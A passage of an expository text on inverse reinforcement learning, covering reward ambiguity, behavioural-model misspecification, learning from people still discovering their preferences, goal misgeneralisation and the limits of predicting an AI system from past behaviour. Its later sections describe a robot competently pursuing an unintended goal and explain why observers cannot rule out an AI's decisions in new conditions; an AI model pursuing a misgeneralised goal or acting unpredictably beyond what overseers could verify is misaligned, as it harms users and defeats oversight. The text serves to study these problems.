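Skalse and Abate show that all the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour rank every policy in the same order, if the behavioural model is right and the robot acts in the environment in which it learned. The second condition is a problem for assistive robots, which are useful mainly because they can do things that the person can't. Skalse and Abate's transfer theorems show that even a small change in the environment can remove the guarantee.

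### Narrowing the set

Cao and colleagues worked out how much freedom remains for a person whose choices follow the same exponential formula. Let π(a | s) be the probability that she takes action a in state s. Choose any number v(s) for each state, to stand for how much she expects to gain from there on. Then exactly one reward function produces both her behaviour and those expectations:

r(s, a) = (1/β) · ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next states)

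Setting v to 0 everywhere gives Rawat and Rust's example, the logarithm of each choice's probability. Any other v fits the behaviour just as well.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. Suppose a kitchen has 50 states with 4 possible actions in each. The reward function consists of 200 numbers. In each state, the probabilities of her choosing each action must add up to 1, so three of them determine the fourth, and watching her yields only 150 numbers. That leaves 50 free, one for each state. According to Cao and colleagues, this happens because every choice reflects both an immediate reward and the value of whatever follows, and behaviour shows only the two together.

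One response is to choose a reward function by convention. Economists often set the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing, to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this to a wider family of conventions and proves that each picks out a single reward function. A convention is not evidence about what the person prefers. The choice of convention makes no difference when comparing policies in the same environment, but it can matter when the robot's actions have different effects from the person's. If an engineer sets the effort of reaching to zero, the robot will conclude that the woman prefers the plastic cup by 2.2. If the engineer instead sets the value of drinking to zero for both cups, the robot will attribute the whole 2.2 to effort and have no reason to prefer either cup.

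The robot could distinguish between these preferences by watching her in a second environment. Suppose it swaps the cups, putting the glass on the low shelf and the plastic cup on the high one. The log-odds of her taking the plastic cup are now p − k. If she likes plastic and reaching is easy, she will still take it nine times in ten. If she likes glass and reaching is hard, the log-odds will be −4.2, and she will take the plastic cup less than 2 percent of the time. The average of the log-odds in the two environments is p.

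Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an observer sees someone act on the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, only one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant. Observing two people with the same reward function but different discount factors can also be enough. An impatient person gives more weight to the effort of reaching and less to the drink that follows, so comparing her with a patient person helps to separate the effect of the effort from that of the drink.

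The environments have to differ enough to change her choices measurably. Raising the glass by another centimetre would create a new environment, but her choices would change so little that small errors in measuring the change would become large errors in p. The result also requires that her preferences be the same in both environments and that the observer know β.

Observing more people can help narrow down the possible preferences, as can observing them in more environments. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine demonstrations from several people, none of whom has to be very good at the task. They keep only the reward functions under which every person comes within a stated amount of the best possible result. Adding a person may shrink this set but cannot enlarge it. A reward function that scores everything the same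 always remains, because nobody falls short under it.

The method needs somebody to state in advance how far each person may fall short of perfect rationality. Cao and colleagues need β, which also describes how rational people are. So far, the robot has simply been given both.

### When nobody knows how rational the person is

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examine what happens when a robot has to infer a person's rationality as well as their preferences. They describe the person as a pair made up of a reward function and a **planner**, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, habits and biases. A behavioural model is, in effect, the robot's guess at the planner.

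Armstrong and Mindermann make the robot's task as easy as they can by assuming that it already knows what the person would do in every situation. The robot only has to split that behaviour into a planner and a reward function. They then prove that any reward function fits any behaviour. In their one-line proof, they pair any reward function they like with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

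So the woman may detest plastic and take the plastic cup anyway, because her planner always takes it. Less extreme versions of this are common. Suppose the robot swaps the cups and she goes on taking the plastic one, now from the high shelf. She may like plastic, or she may like glass and take plastic out of habit. Observing her in new environments no longer settles which she prefers, because a planner can include a different quirk for each one.

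Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a robot can do because of this ignorance. The theorem is about **regret**, the difference between the best result the robot could have achieved and the result it did achieve. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

The cups show where the half comes from. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the worst mistake is to bring a cup worth −1 when the other is worth 1, for a regret of 2. A robot that always brings plastic risks the full 2, and so does one that always brings glass. A robot that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 in either case, half the maximum, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Behaviour alone can't rule out a regret this large, but the theorem doesn't imply that the robot will probably do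 this badly.

### Why simple explanations do not help

Scientists often have several explanations that fit the same evidence, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. This can work for reward functions when the behavioural model is fixed. Shehab and colleagues, for example, assume that a person's reward function changes only rarely over time, and give an efficient algorithm for finding the one with the fewest changes.

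Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity fails when the planner is unknown too. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three pairs that fit any behaviour and that nobody would accept as a description of a person. For a woman who always takes the plastic cup, the pairs are:

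| Planner | Reward function | What a robot that served it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the plastic cup whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she actually does, 0 for anything else | Keep her routine exactly as it is |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she actually does, 0 for anything else | Get her to do something else |

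The pairs in the table are about as simple as any pair that fits the person's behaviour can be. A program can reproduce the behaviour by running a fitting pair's planner on its reward function, which takes hardly any extra code. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each pair in the table needs only that program plus a line or two, such as "score 1 for whatever this program would do".

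They argue that a sensible pair has to contain more, because it has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. In one experiment the number was the last digits of participants' social security numbers. A sensible planner would have to include the exact strength of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. As further evidence, they note that people disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and within them, and that some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. The pair must therefore contain information that is not in the behaviour.

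This is the least certain part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the complexity of a sensible pair without already having one.

Their most worrying result, which doesn't depend on this, is that a preference for simplicity can't separate a person's real reward function from its exact opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward function leaves the behaviour the same, because the new planner does for any reward function what the old one would have done for its opposite. A woman who likes glass and is fairly good at getting what she likes can then be described as disliking glass and being equally good at getting what she dislikes. The second description is longer than the first only by the code for two minus signs. A robot that served the opposite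 reward function would do the worst thing possible every time. If it gave the two reward functions equal odds, they would cancel, and every action would look equally good.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this doesn't solve the problem. They also consider limiting the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward function alone, but the table already contains pairs with a trivial planner and a pair with a trivial reward function, which would satisfy those limits. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but they expect someone could build other bad pairs that meet this requirement.

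### How strong is the result?

One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Their results hold for languages in which operations such as negation, or finding the largest number in a list, take little code, and they acknowledge that a reasonable language has no settled definition. I think the objection is logically sound, but it doesn't help the robot much, because whoever designed that language would already need to know the sensible pair.

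Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where a preference for simplicity works well. Physicists also infer two things together, the laws of nature and the initial conditions, and someone could construct absurd pairs of those too. But if two pairs predict the same observations, a physicist who only wants predictions can use either. A robot needs to do more than predict what the woman will do. It acts on the reward function alone, so it has to separate that correctly from the other half of the pair.

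People infer each other's preferences from behaviour all the time, which is the most natural objection to the theorem. Anyone who saw a woman in a wheelchair stretch for a glass and give up would conclude that she wanted the glass, not that she wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people make such judgements and often reach the same ones. Since their theorem applies to human observers as much as to robots, they conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour.

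They call these **normative assumptions**, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that no amount of observation can establish. They propose finding a small set of them, building it into the robot and having the robot learn the rest from data. The Boltzmann formula is already one such assumption, but they think it is too strong because people's biases are not random, while simplicity is too weak. They hope an assumption of intermediate strength will be enough, and cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues on inferring a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sightedness.

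They also consider looking at how a person reaches a decision, using a poker game as an example. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would allow Bob to beat her, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls his bet, and two exactly opposite reward functions could explain why. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will probably beat her.

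Someone who could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program might see whether she was working from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would still have to assume that a variable labelled "Bob's behaviour" represented his behaviour. In real life we would watch Alice on other occasions, such as when she knew which cards Bob held. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work for a human Alice, but only because we already assume so much about other people.

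I think shared human assumptions are enough to rule out the pairs in the table, and probably the one with the minus signs. No one designing a kitchen robot will seriously consider that its user wants the opposite of everything she goes after. The theorem shows that the designer has to assume this is false, because no one can rule it out from the data. Shared assumptions help much less with the original question about the cups. A liking for plastic and a shelf too high to reach easily are both ordinary explanations, and sensible people who had seen only the tally would disagree about which was right.

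To settle that question, the robot could swap the cups or ask her which she would like. Asking is quicker, but her answer is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. Any answer she gives would also fit the opposite preference, combined with a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants. The robot has to assume that she generally means what she says, which is about as safe as a normative assumption can be. Even so, she may say "plastic is fine" because she doesn't want to be a nuisance.

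## What happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong

If the woman says "plastic is fine" only to avoid being a nuisance, a robot that takes her at her word will be sure, wrongly, that she doesn't mind plastic. **Misspecification** is a mismatch like this between the truth and the robot's assumptions about the person or the preferences she might have.

A misspecified robot can settle on a single wrong answer. This differs from ambiguity, where a robot that has learned only that p + k = 2.2 still has several possible answers and can represent its uncertainty. Suppose a stiff shoulder keeps the woman from reaching the high shelf nine mornings in ten, and she takes the glass whenever she can. She again takes plastic on nine mornings and glass on one, the only morning when she has a choice. Suppose the robot assumes she can always reach both shelves and considers only two candidates: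 she takes plastic nine times in ten, or she takes glass nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the ten mornings then favour plastic by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. More mornings like these will strengthen the robot's wrong conclusion.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general case. Call the person's true reward function R\*, the way she really turns preferences into behaviour g, and the robot's behavioural model f. Given unlimited data, the robot settles on a reward function R_H for which

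f(R_H) = g(R\*)

The robot infers what a person who fit its model would have to want to behave as this person does. If f and g are the same, the only remaining problem is ambiguity, but if they differ, R_H may be far from R\* however long the robot watches.

A robot can be wrong about several things:

- *Her biases.* She may give too much weight to the next few minutes, or overestimate her control over chance events.
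- *Her options.* She may not have noticed the glass, or not have been able to reach it.
- *Her beliefs.* She may think that all the glasses are chipped.
- *Her knowledge of her own preferences.* She may still be finding out which cup she likes.

The robot's list of possible preferences can also leave out something she cares about, such as keeping her coffee from spilling.

The robot's model of the person will almost certainly be wrong in some way. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Designers therefore need to know whether a nearly correct model will give them a nearly correct reward function.

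### How much error the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate use two standards of success. The stricter one requires the learned reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward function, which matters whenever the robot can't carry out the best policy and must choose among the rest. The looser one requires the two functions to agree only on which policies are best. Their theorems give exact conditions for meeting each standard.

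| The robot assumes that the person is | Errors it can make and still learn the full ranking | Errors it can make and still learn the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong value of β, and nothing else | Any error, as long as the person takes the best action most often and every action sometimes |
| Perfectly rational | It cannot learn the ranking even without an error | None |

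A wrong β is harmless if the person's true β is the same in every situation, because the error then only rescales the rewards. Suppose the woman is half asleep in the mornings. The right cup is worth 2 units more to her then, but her β is only 0.25, so she picks it 62 percent of the time. In the evenings the right cup is worth 1 unit more and her β is 1, so she picks it 73 percent of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 all day will infer gaps of 0.5 in the morning and 1 in the evening. It will correctly infer which cup she prefers at both times, but if it can help only once a day, it will come in the evening, when getting the right cup matters half as much to her.

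Even the looser standard excludes many ordinary mistakes. If the woman wrongly believes that the glasses are chipped, the cup she takes most often is not the one that would suit her best, so a robot using the Boltzmann model may be wrong about which one she would prefer.

A robot that models a person as perfectly rational does badly because it treats every action she takes as one of the best available. If she chose a glass on one morning out of ten and the plastic cup on the other nine, the robot would infer that the two are exactly as good as each other.

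The theorems also require the robot to know how the world responds to the person's actions and how much she discounts later rewards. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors in this knowledge would do little harm, but they left the question for later work.

### When a tiny error is enough

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate found that if the robot's discount factor differs from the person's at all, there is no guarantee that the distance between the learned reward function and the true one will be less than 0.5.

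This happens because of potential shaping, which shifts reward between steps. Suppose two people can walk to a shop directly or through a park, and both have a discount factor of 0.98. They have the same rewards, except that the second person gains an extra 980 on entering the park and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. The discounted loss is 0.98 × 1,000 = 980, which cancels the gain, so the two people behave identically and the robot learns the same reward function for both. But if the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.99, the loss counts for 990. Going through the park is then worth 10 units less for the second person than for the first, so one learned reward function can't be right for both. Scaling up the gain and loss together makes this difference as large as we like.

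A mistake about the surroundings can have the same effect. On Skalse and Abate's slippery floor, someone who steps to the right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally forward to the right, or diagonally back to the right. Suppose one person gains 1 from each of those landings, while another loses 1 from landing directly to the right but gains 2 from each diagonal. Stepping right is worth 1 on average to both. If their rewards for moving left are the same with the signs reversed, they behave identically on this floor. On a dry floor, where people land where they aim, the first wants to go right and the second wants to go left. A robot that watched either of them without knowing the floor was slippery could not tell which way to take them.

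Getting the discount factor exactly right is not realistic. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount vary widely, and in their longer treatment of the subject they cite a large body of research suggesting that people don't discount at a constant rate.

But these theorems describe the worst case. A single pair of reward functions that misleads the robot removes the guarantee, even if most others are safe, and cases like the 1,000-unit deposit on a local park are rare. An engineer could leave the misleading reward functions off the robot's list, but would then need to be confident that the list still included the person's real one.

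### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but their first result is also discouraging. They consider actions that vary continuously, such as how hard someone pushes a robot's arm. For any set of recorded pushes, they show how to construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts, but whose reward function the robot gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

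Their construction changes the probabilities of only the pushes that the robot recorded. The imaginary person might be strongly biased about a push of 3.21 newtons but not about one of 3.20. Hong and colleagues think real biases are unlikely to look like this, so they add an assumption, called strong log-concavity, that excludes such people. Roughly, it means that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising the reward further never makes that action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets even better.

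They also assume that only one reward function fits the data. Under both assumptions they prove that

average squared error in the reward function ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the model and the person

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the person actually meets. The constant c is larger when the fit worsens faster as the reward function moves away from the best one. Halving the gap halves the limit on the error, so even modest improvements to models of people lower that limit.

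A steady limit can still be a very high one. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues show that the gap is at most

2 · A · R / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) × the difference between γ₁ and γ₂

where A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors of the model and the person. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this comes to 400. For comparison, if a person always takes the same one of four actions and the model expects a random choice, the gap is only about 1.4. In this case the formula promises nothing useful.

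Their experiments were more encouraging than that calculation. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a simple video game about landing a spacecraft, and a robot had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then gradually changed the robot's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The robot's error shrank as the model improved, and no small flaw in the model caused a sudden large error. But the robot only had to infer one number, which is much easier than inferring what someone wants in a kitchen.

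Both sets of theorems can be true because they make different demands:

- *Ambiguity.* Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits best, which rules out the hidden deposits that Skalse and Abate's examples depend on.
- *Averages.* Hong and colleagues limit the average error over the data a person is likely to produce. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every reward function she might have.
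- *Distance.* Hong and colleagues compare the numbers that define two reward functions, while Skalse and Abate compare the rankings that result. A reward of 0.01 for plastic and a reward of 0.01 for glass are numerically close, but a robot would bring opposite cups.

Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a single best fit fails in most real cases and that log-concavity is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and warn that relying on their result where its conditions don't hold could produce "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it". Their result is a reasonable guide for a robot choosing among a few well-understood possibilities, but a general household robot is closer to the situation Skalse and Abate describe.

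### Known and unknown biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much worse a robot is at inferring what a person wants when it is wrong about the person's biases. They simulated the people, because researchers can't assign a bias to a real person or know for certain what that person wants. Each simulated person had one of eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments, and the robot had to work out which of 64 reward functions each person had.

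When the robot treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had never watched them. For example, a person might head for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot then concludes that the distant reward can't be much better, when it may be.

More surprisingly, when the robot knew the person's bias, at least some degree of seven of the eight kinds of irrationality made people's preferences easier to infer than those of perfectly rational people. Chan and colleagues also showed this with simulated drivers merging into traffic. The robot considered four possible sets of preferences and began by giving each a probability of 25 percent. After watching drivers who planned three steps ahead, it typically gave the right set about 50 percent. After watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead, it still gave the right set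 only 25 percent, because those drivers all merged in the same place whatever they wanted. Drivers who planned three steps ahead and cared enough about speed swung off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference.

So people's irrationality does less harm than the robot's failure to account for it. In many cases, a robot given the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. A designer who knows that people are short-sighted can therefore improve the robot's inferences before anyone has measured how short-sighted they are.

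Designers still have to find out which biases a person has. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

### Options the person never had

The woman with the stiff shoulder chooses well from the cups she can reach, so she has no bias. The robot is wrong about which cups she can reach. The options a person could actually have taken are called their **choice set**. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when a robot gets this set wrong.

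In the paper's main example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues then ran simulations on four grids containing patches of lava and a goal worth 2 points. In each run, a simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set, and the robot interpreted it using the choice set it assumed she had. They measured how many points the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. The median loss was zero in every category of error they tested, so the mistake often didn't change what the robot did.

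The exception was a category in which the best route was only in the robot's set and the person also had routes that the robot had not considered. The average loss there was 2.06 points and the largest was 24.7. In the two most similar categories, the average losses were 0.23 and about zero.

The large losses came from cases where the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. Suppose a person can show the robot only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumes she could have picked other routes, all of them shorter and with less lava. Her choice therefore looks like the worst one available, and the robot infers that she prefers long routes with a lot of lava.

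Some errors were harmless on average. If the best route is in both the person's choice set and the robot's, and one set contains the other, swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain. On average, the robot lost 0.04 points when its set was too small and gained 0.04 when it was too large. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set, which also makes the robot more likely to know of something worse than what the person chose. This should prevent some of the most extreme mistakes, but it wouldn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's set was already too large.

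They mostly drew the choice sets at random, which they admit is unrealistic. In one further test, they simulated a believable human habit. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people usually take a goal to be where something ends. A route that stayed away from the goal would have avoided the lava altogether, but she never considered it. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected it, and lost 0.67 points.

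### People who are still finding out what they like

So far we have assumed that the person knows what she wants. Someone who has just moved into a flat may need weeks to find out which cup she likes or how she wants her desk arranged, and her early choices are partly experiments.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a standard puzzle about a row of slot machines whose payouts the player can learn only by playing. Here, the person asks for a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the person sees the payout. If she already knows which machine is best and only occasionally asks for the wrong one, the robot can play the one she has asked for most often. On average, it will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasts.

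If the woman is still learning what she likes, the same strategy can fail permanently. Suppose she knows what the plastic cup is like but has used a glass only once, and that glass happened to be chipped. She asks for plastic, which also leads in the robot's tally, so the robot brings plastic. She gets no new experience of glass, so she keeps asking for plastic, and the robot keeps inferring that she prefers it. She could fall into the same habit without the robot's help, but a robot that modeled her as still learning could get her out of it.

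Chan and colleagues show that such a robot can succeed by usually bringing what she has asked for most, while still trying every option occasionally, and less often as time goes on. This works if she most often asks for whatever has turned out best so far. Because the robot keeps trying every option, it will sometimes bring a glass to someone who asked for plastic.

Good learners are also not always the easiest to help. Working alone, someone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one will never settle on the best option. But the robot can tell from each request exactly how the last choice turned out, so the two together can do as well as the best possible player.

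Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a robot that only watches a person learn. They prove results for two kinds of learner. The first improves until her average loss, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. The robot can learn which option is best for her by assuming it is whatever she chose last, but it can't reliably learn anything more. For example, a woman who takes the plastic cup every day may like it far more than the glass, or may like them equally.

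The second kind of learner makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on her current estimates of what she likes, which gradually become accurate. The robot can recover the whole reward function from the tally of her choices, because her early experiments make up a shrinking share of it. Suppose the woman chooses at random for ten mornings and after that takes plastic 90 percent of the time. The robot's estimate of the gap from the tally will average about 1.8 after 100 mornings and 2.15 after 1,000, compared with a true gap of 2.2.

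This result requires the robot to know β, and the guarantee weakens if the person rarely takes one of the options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that real people may never estimate their own preferences perfectly, whereas this kind of learner eventually does.

That leaves the weaker result, which identifies only the best action. They caution that this might not be very useful in practice, because a robot may need a reward function that still works in a different environment, such as a kitchen where the robot does the reaching.

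## From a learned preference to an action nobody expected

A reward function can appear to work perfectly in one kitchen and still fail in a different one. Suppose the robot describes each cup or glass by two features, its material and its shelf. In ten observations, it has seen the woman take the plastic cup from the low shelf nine times and the glass from the high shelf once. Her choices fit a reward function that gives 2.2 for plastic and nothing for the shelf, but they also fit one that gives 2.2 for the low shelf and nothing for plastic.

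Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and then plan as if it were the true one. Suppose this robot's program picks the one about the low shelf. For months it fetches the plastic cup, which is what she wants, and nobody who tests it in that kitchen can find a fault. Then her sister tidies up, moving the cup to the high shelf and putting the cat's steel bowl on the low one.

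| Option | Score if plastic is worth 2.2 | Score if the low shelf is worth 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before: plastic cup, low shelf | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Before: glass, high shelf | 0 | 0 |
| After: plastic cup, high shelf | 2.2 | 0 |
| After: glass, high shelf | 0 | 0 |
| After: cat's bowl, low shelf | 0 | 2.2 |

The next morning the robot brings her water in the cat's bowl.

The error was there from the start, but it made no difference until the cupboard contained something that the two functions scored differently. Planning then made the mistake much more frequent. If the cupboard held thirty things to drink from and only the bowl was on the low shelf, a robot that picked at random would bring the bowl about three times in a hundred. A robot that plans will bring it every morning, because it searches for whatever its reward function scores highest. Engineers call it causal confusion when a learner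 gives credit to something that merely accompanied what the person cared about, and researchers have studied it in a robot feeding task.

### How this differs from other failures

A robot that dropped the cup because its gripper was worn would also surprise everyone, but the robot that brings the bowl acts skilfully. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates the two cases. In **capability misgeneralisation**, a system acts incompetently outside the conditions it was trained in. In **goal misgeneralisation**, it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a simulated agent trained with a coin that was always in the same place. When the coin is moved, the agent can still get past the obstacles, but it goes to the wrong place.

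The two failures need different repairs. A better gripper or a better model of how objects move reduces breakages. But a clumsy robot with the wrong reward function might have failed to pick up the bowl. *The Alignment Problem* points out that the same improvements can make matters worse in such a robot, because it then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

Nobody wrote a bad objective either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that a system can learn an undesired goal even when the specification is correct, and distinguishes this failure from specification gaming, in which the designers' specification has a flaw they did not foresee. That distinction is less clear for a robot that infers preferences. No engineer wrote "2.2 for the low shelf", but an engineer chose the two features and left out whether the cat eats from that shelf.

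Random error is easier to recognize. A robot with a noisy camera will bring the wrong thing only some of the time, and averaging over more mornings helps, whereas the robot in the tidied kitchen brings the bowl every time.

### Why no guarantee carries over

Skalse and Abate prove that a robot can't be sure of avoiding this, even with the right behavioural model and unlimited data. Their transfer theorems cover the three standard behavioural models, which treat the person as perfectly rational, as Boltzmann-rational, or as a close variant of Boltzmann-rational. If the world responds to actions even slightly differently from before, in even one state, two reward functions that fit the old behaviour can rank all policies in opposite orders in the new conditions. The same holds if the robot discounts the future differently from the person, unless actions make no difference to what happens next.

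These theorems are harsher than the results about misspecification, because here the robot has made no mistake about the person.

When the world changes, the trouble is that her choices revealed only an average over possible results, as with the glass that sometimes broke. On most evenings the woman goes out onto her balcony for a quarter of an hour. One evening in five, her neighbour is out too and they talk, but she can't tell beforehand. Staying in is worth 0 to her. Two reward functions fit:

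- Sitting out is worth 1, with or without the neighbour.
- Sitting out with the neighbour is worth 10, and sitting out alone is worth −1.25. (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × −1.25 = 1.)

Both average 1, so she goes out equally often whichever is true.

Then the neighbour moves away. Going out is now worth 1 under the first function and −1.25 under the second, so the two functions rank the options in opposite orders. If the robot has taken over pushing the wheelchair and adopted the first function, it will keep taking her out to sit alone.

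As with the deposit on the park, a small change does this much damage only if the rewards are extreme. If the neighbour had come out on 19 percent of evenings instead of 20, the answer would have reversed only if talking to the neighbour were worth over 100 units more than sitting alone.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a condition under which a reward function learned from one expert carries over to local changes in how the world responds. For arbitrary changes, which include non-local ones such as a neighbour moving away, the condition requires at least two experts acting in sufficiently different environments.

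Skalse and Abate sketch a more hopeful, probabilistic version, leaving the details to later work. If people's true reward functions are probably simple, and the robot looks for simple ones, it may end up close to the truth most of the time. (Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to simplicity does not apply directly, because here the robot already has a behavioural model.) In the balcony example, however, the simpler function ignores the neighbour, even though company is an ordinary reason for the woman to go outside.

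### What an observer could rule out in advance

Anyone who tries to predict what the robot will do from its past behavior faces the same kind of problem the robot faces when it learns from people. They have watched it behave well in one set of conditions and have to work out what it will do in another.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict about an AI system's decisions from its past behaviour, under assumptions that make prediction easier. They assume that the system always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. They also assume **grounding**, which means that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the conditions where the system learned. Finally, they assume that the observer sees what the system did, in what circumstances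 and how well it turned out, and that the system has tried every decision at least occasionally.

An AI system is **weakly predictable** in new conditions if the observer can rule out at least one decision. It is **strongly predictable** if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, the observer must show that some alternative is better according to every world model that fits the observations. Even weak predictability would be a safety guarantee if the ruled-out decision was the dangerous one.

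Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1, also affects the result. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the AI nor the observer can tell them apart. The clinic now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatment works for each type under each of two models the AI might have learned.

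| Patient type | Usual level | Works without the drug (both models) | Works with the drug, model 1 | Works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | only B | only B | only B |
| 2 | 0 | only B | neither | only A |
| 3 | 0 | only A | only B | only A |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | only B | only A |
| Share helped by A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Share helped by B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

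The models must agree about types 1 and 4, who were already at level 1 without the drug, but they can differ about the other three types, who have never been observed at level 1. With the drug, an AI that has learned model 1 will give B and an AI that has learned model 2 will give A. The two AIs have behaved identically until now, and an observer could not tell them apart by watching them treat any number of further patients without the drug.

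Bellot and colleagues also give the exact condition for ruling a decision out. With two treatments that either work or fail, and no other information about the patient, it simplifies. The observer can rule out A if

P(level 1 and B works) + P(level 1 and A fails) > 1

where the first probability comes from patients who received B and the second from patients who received A. The reasoning behind it is pessimistic bookkeeping. For patients already at level 1, the observer knows the results. For everyone else the observer has to allow for the worst, which is that B would fail for all of them and A would work for all of them. B must come out ahead even so. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so A stays possible. The matching sum for ruling out B is only 0.2.

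Neither probability can be larger than the share of patients who were at level 1. So in this simple case, the observer can rule something out only if the "new" condition already held for more than half of the old patients, in which case it was hardly new to the robot. Suppose it held for 60 percent, and that among them B worked for 80 percent and A for 10 percent. The sum is then 0.48 + 0.54 = 1.02, which is just enough, even though B worked far more often than A.

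Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not how, no record of behaviour, however long, rules out any decision. Partial knowledge of the change helps a little. In one variant, the AI moves to an older population in which 90 percent of patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40 percent before. The observer can then show that B is at worst 0.55 less successful than A among those patients, where the largest possible difference is 1, but it still can't rule out either treatment.

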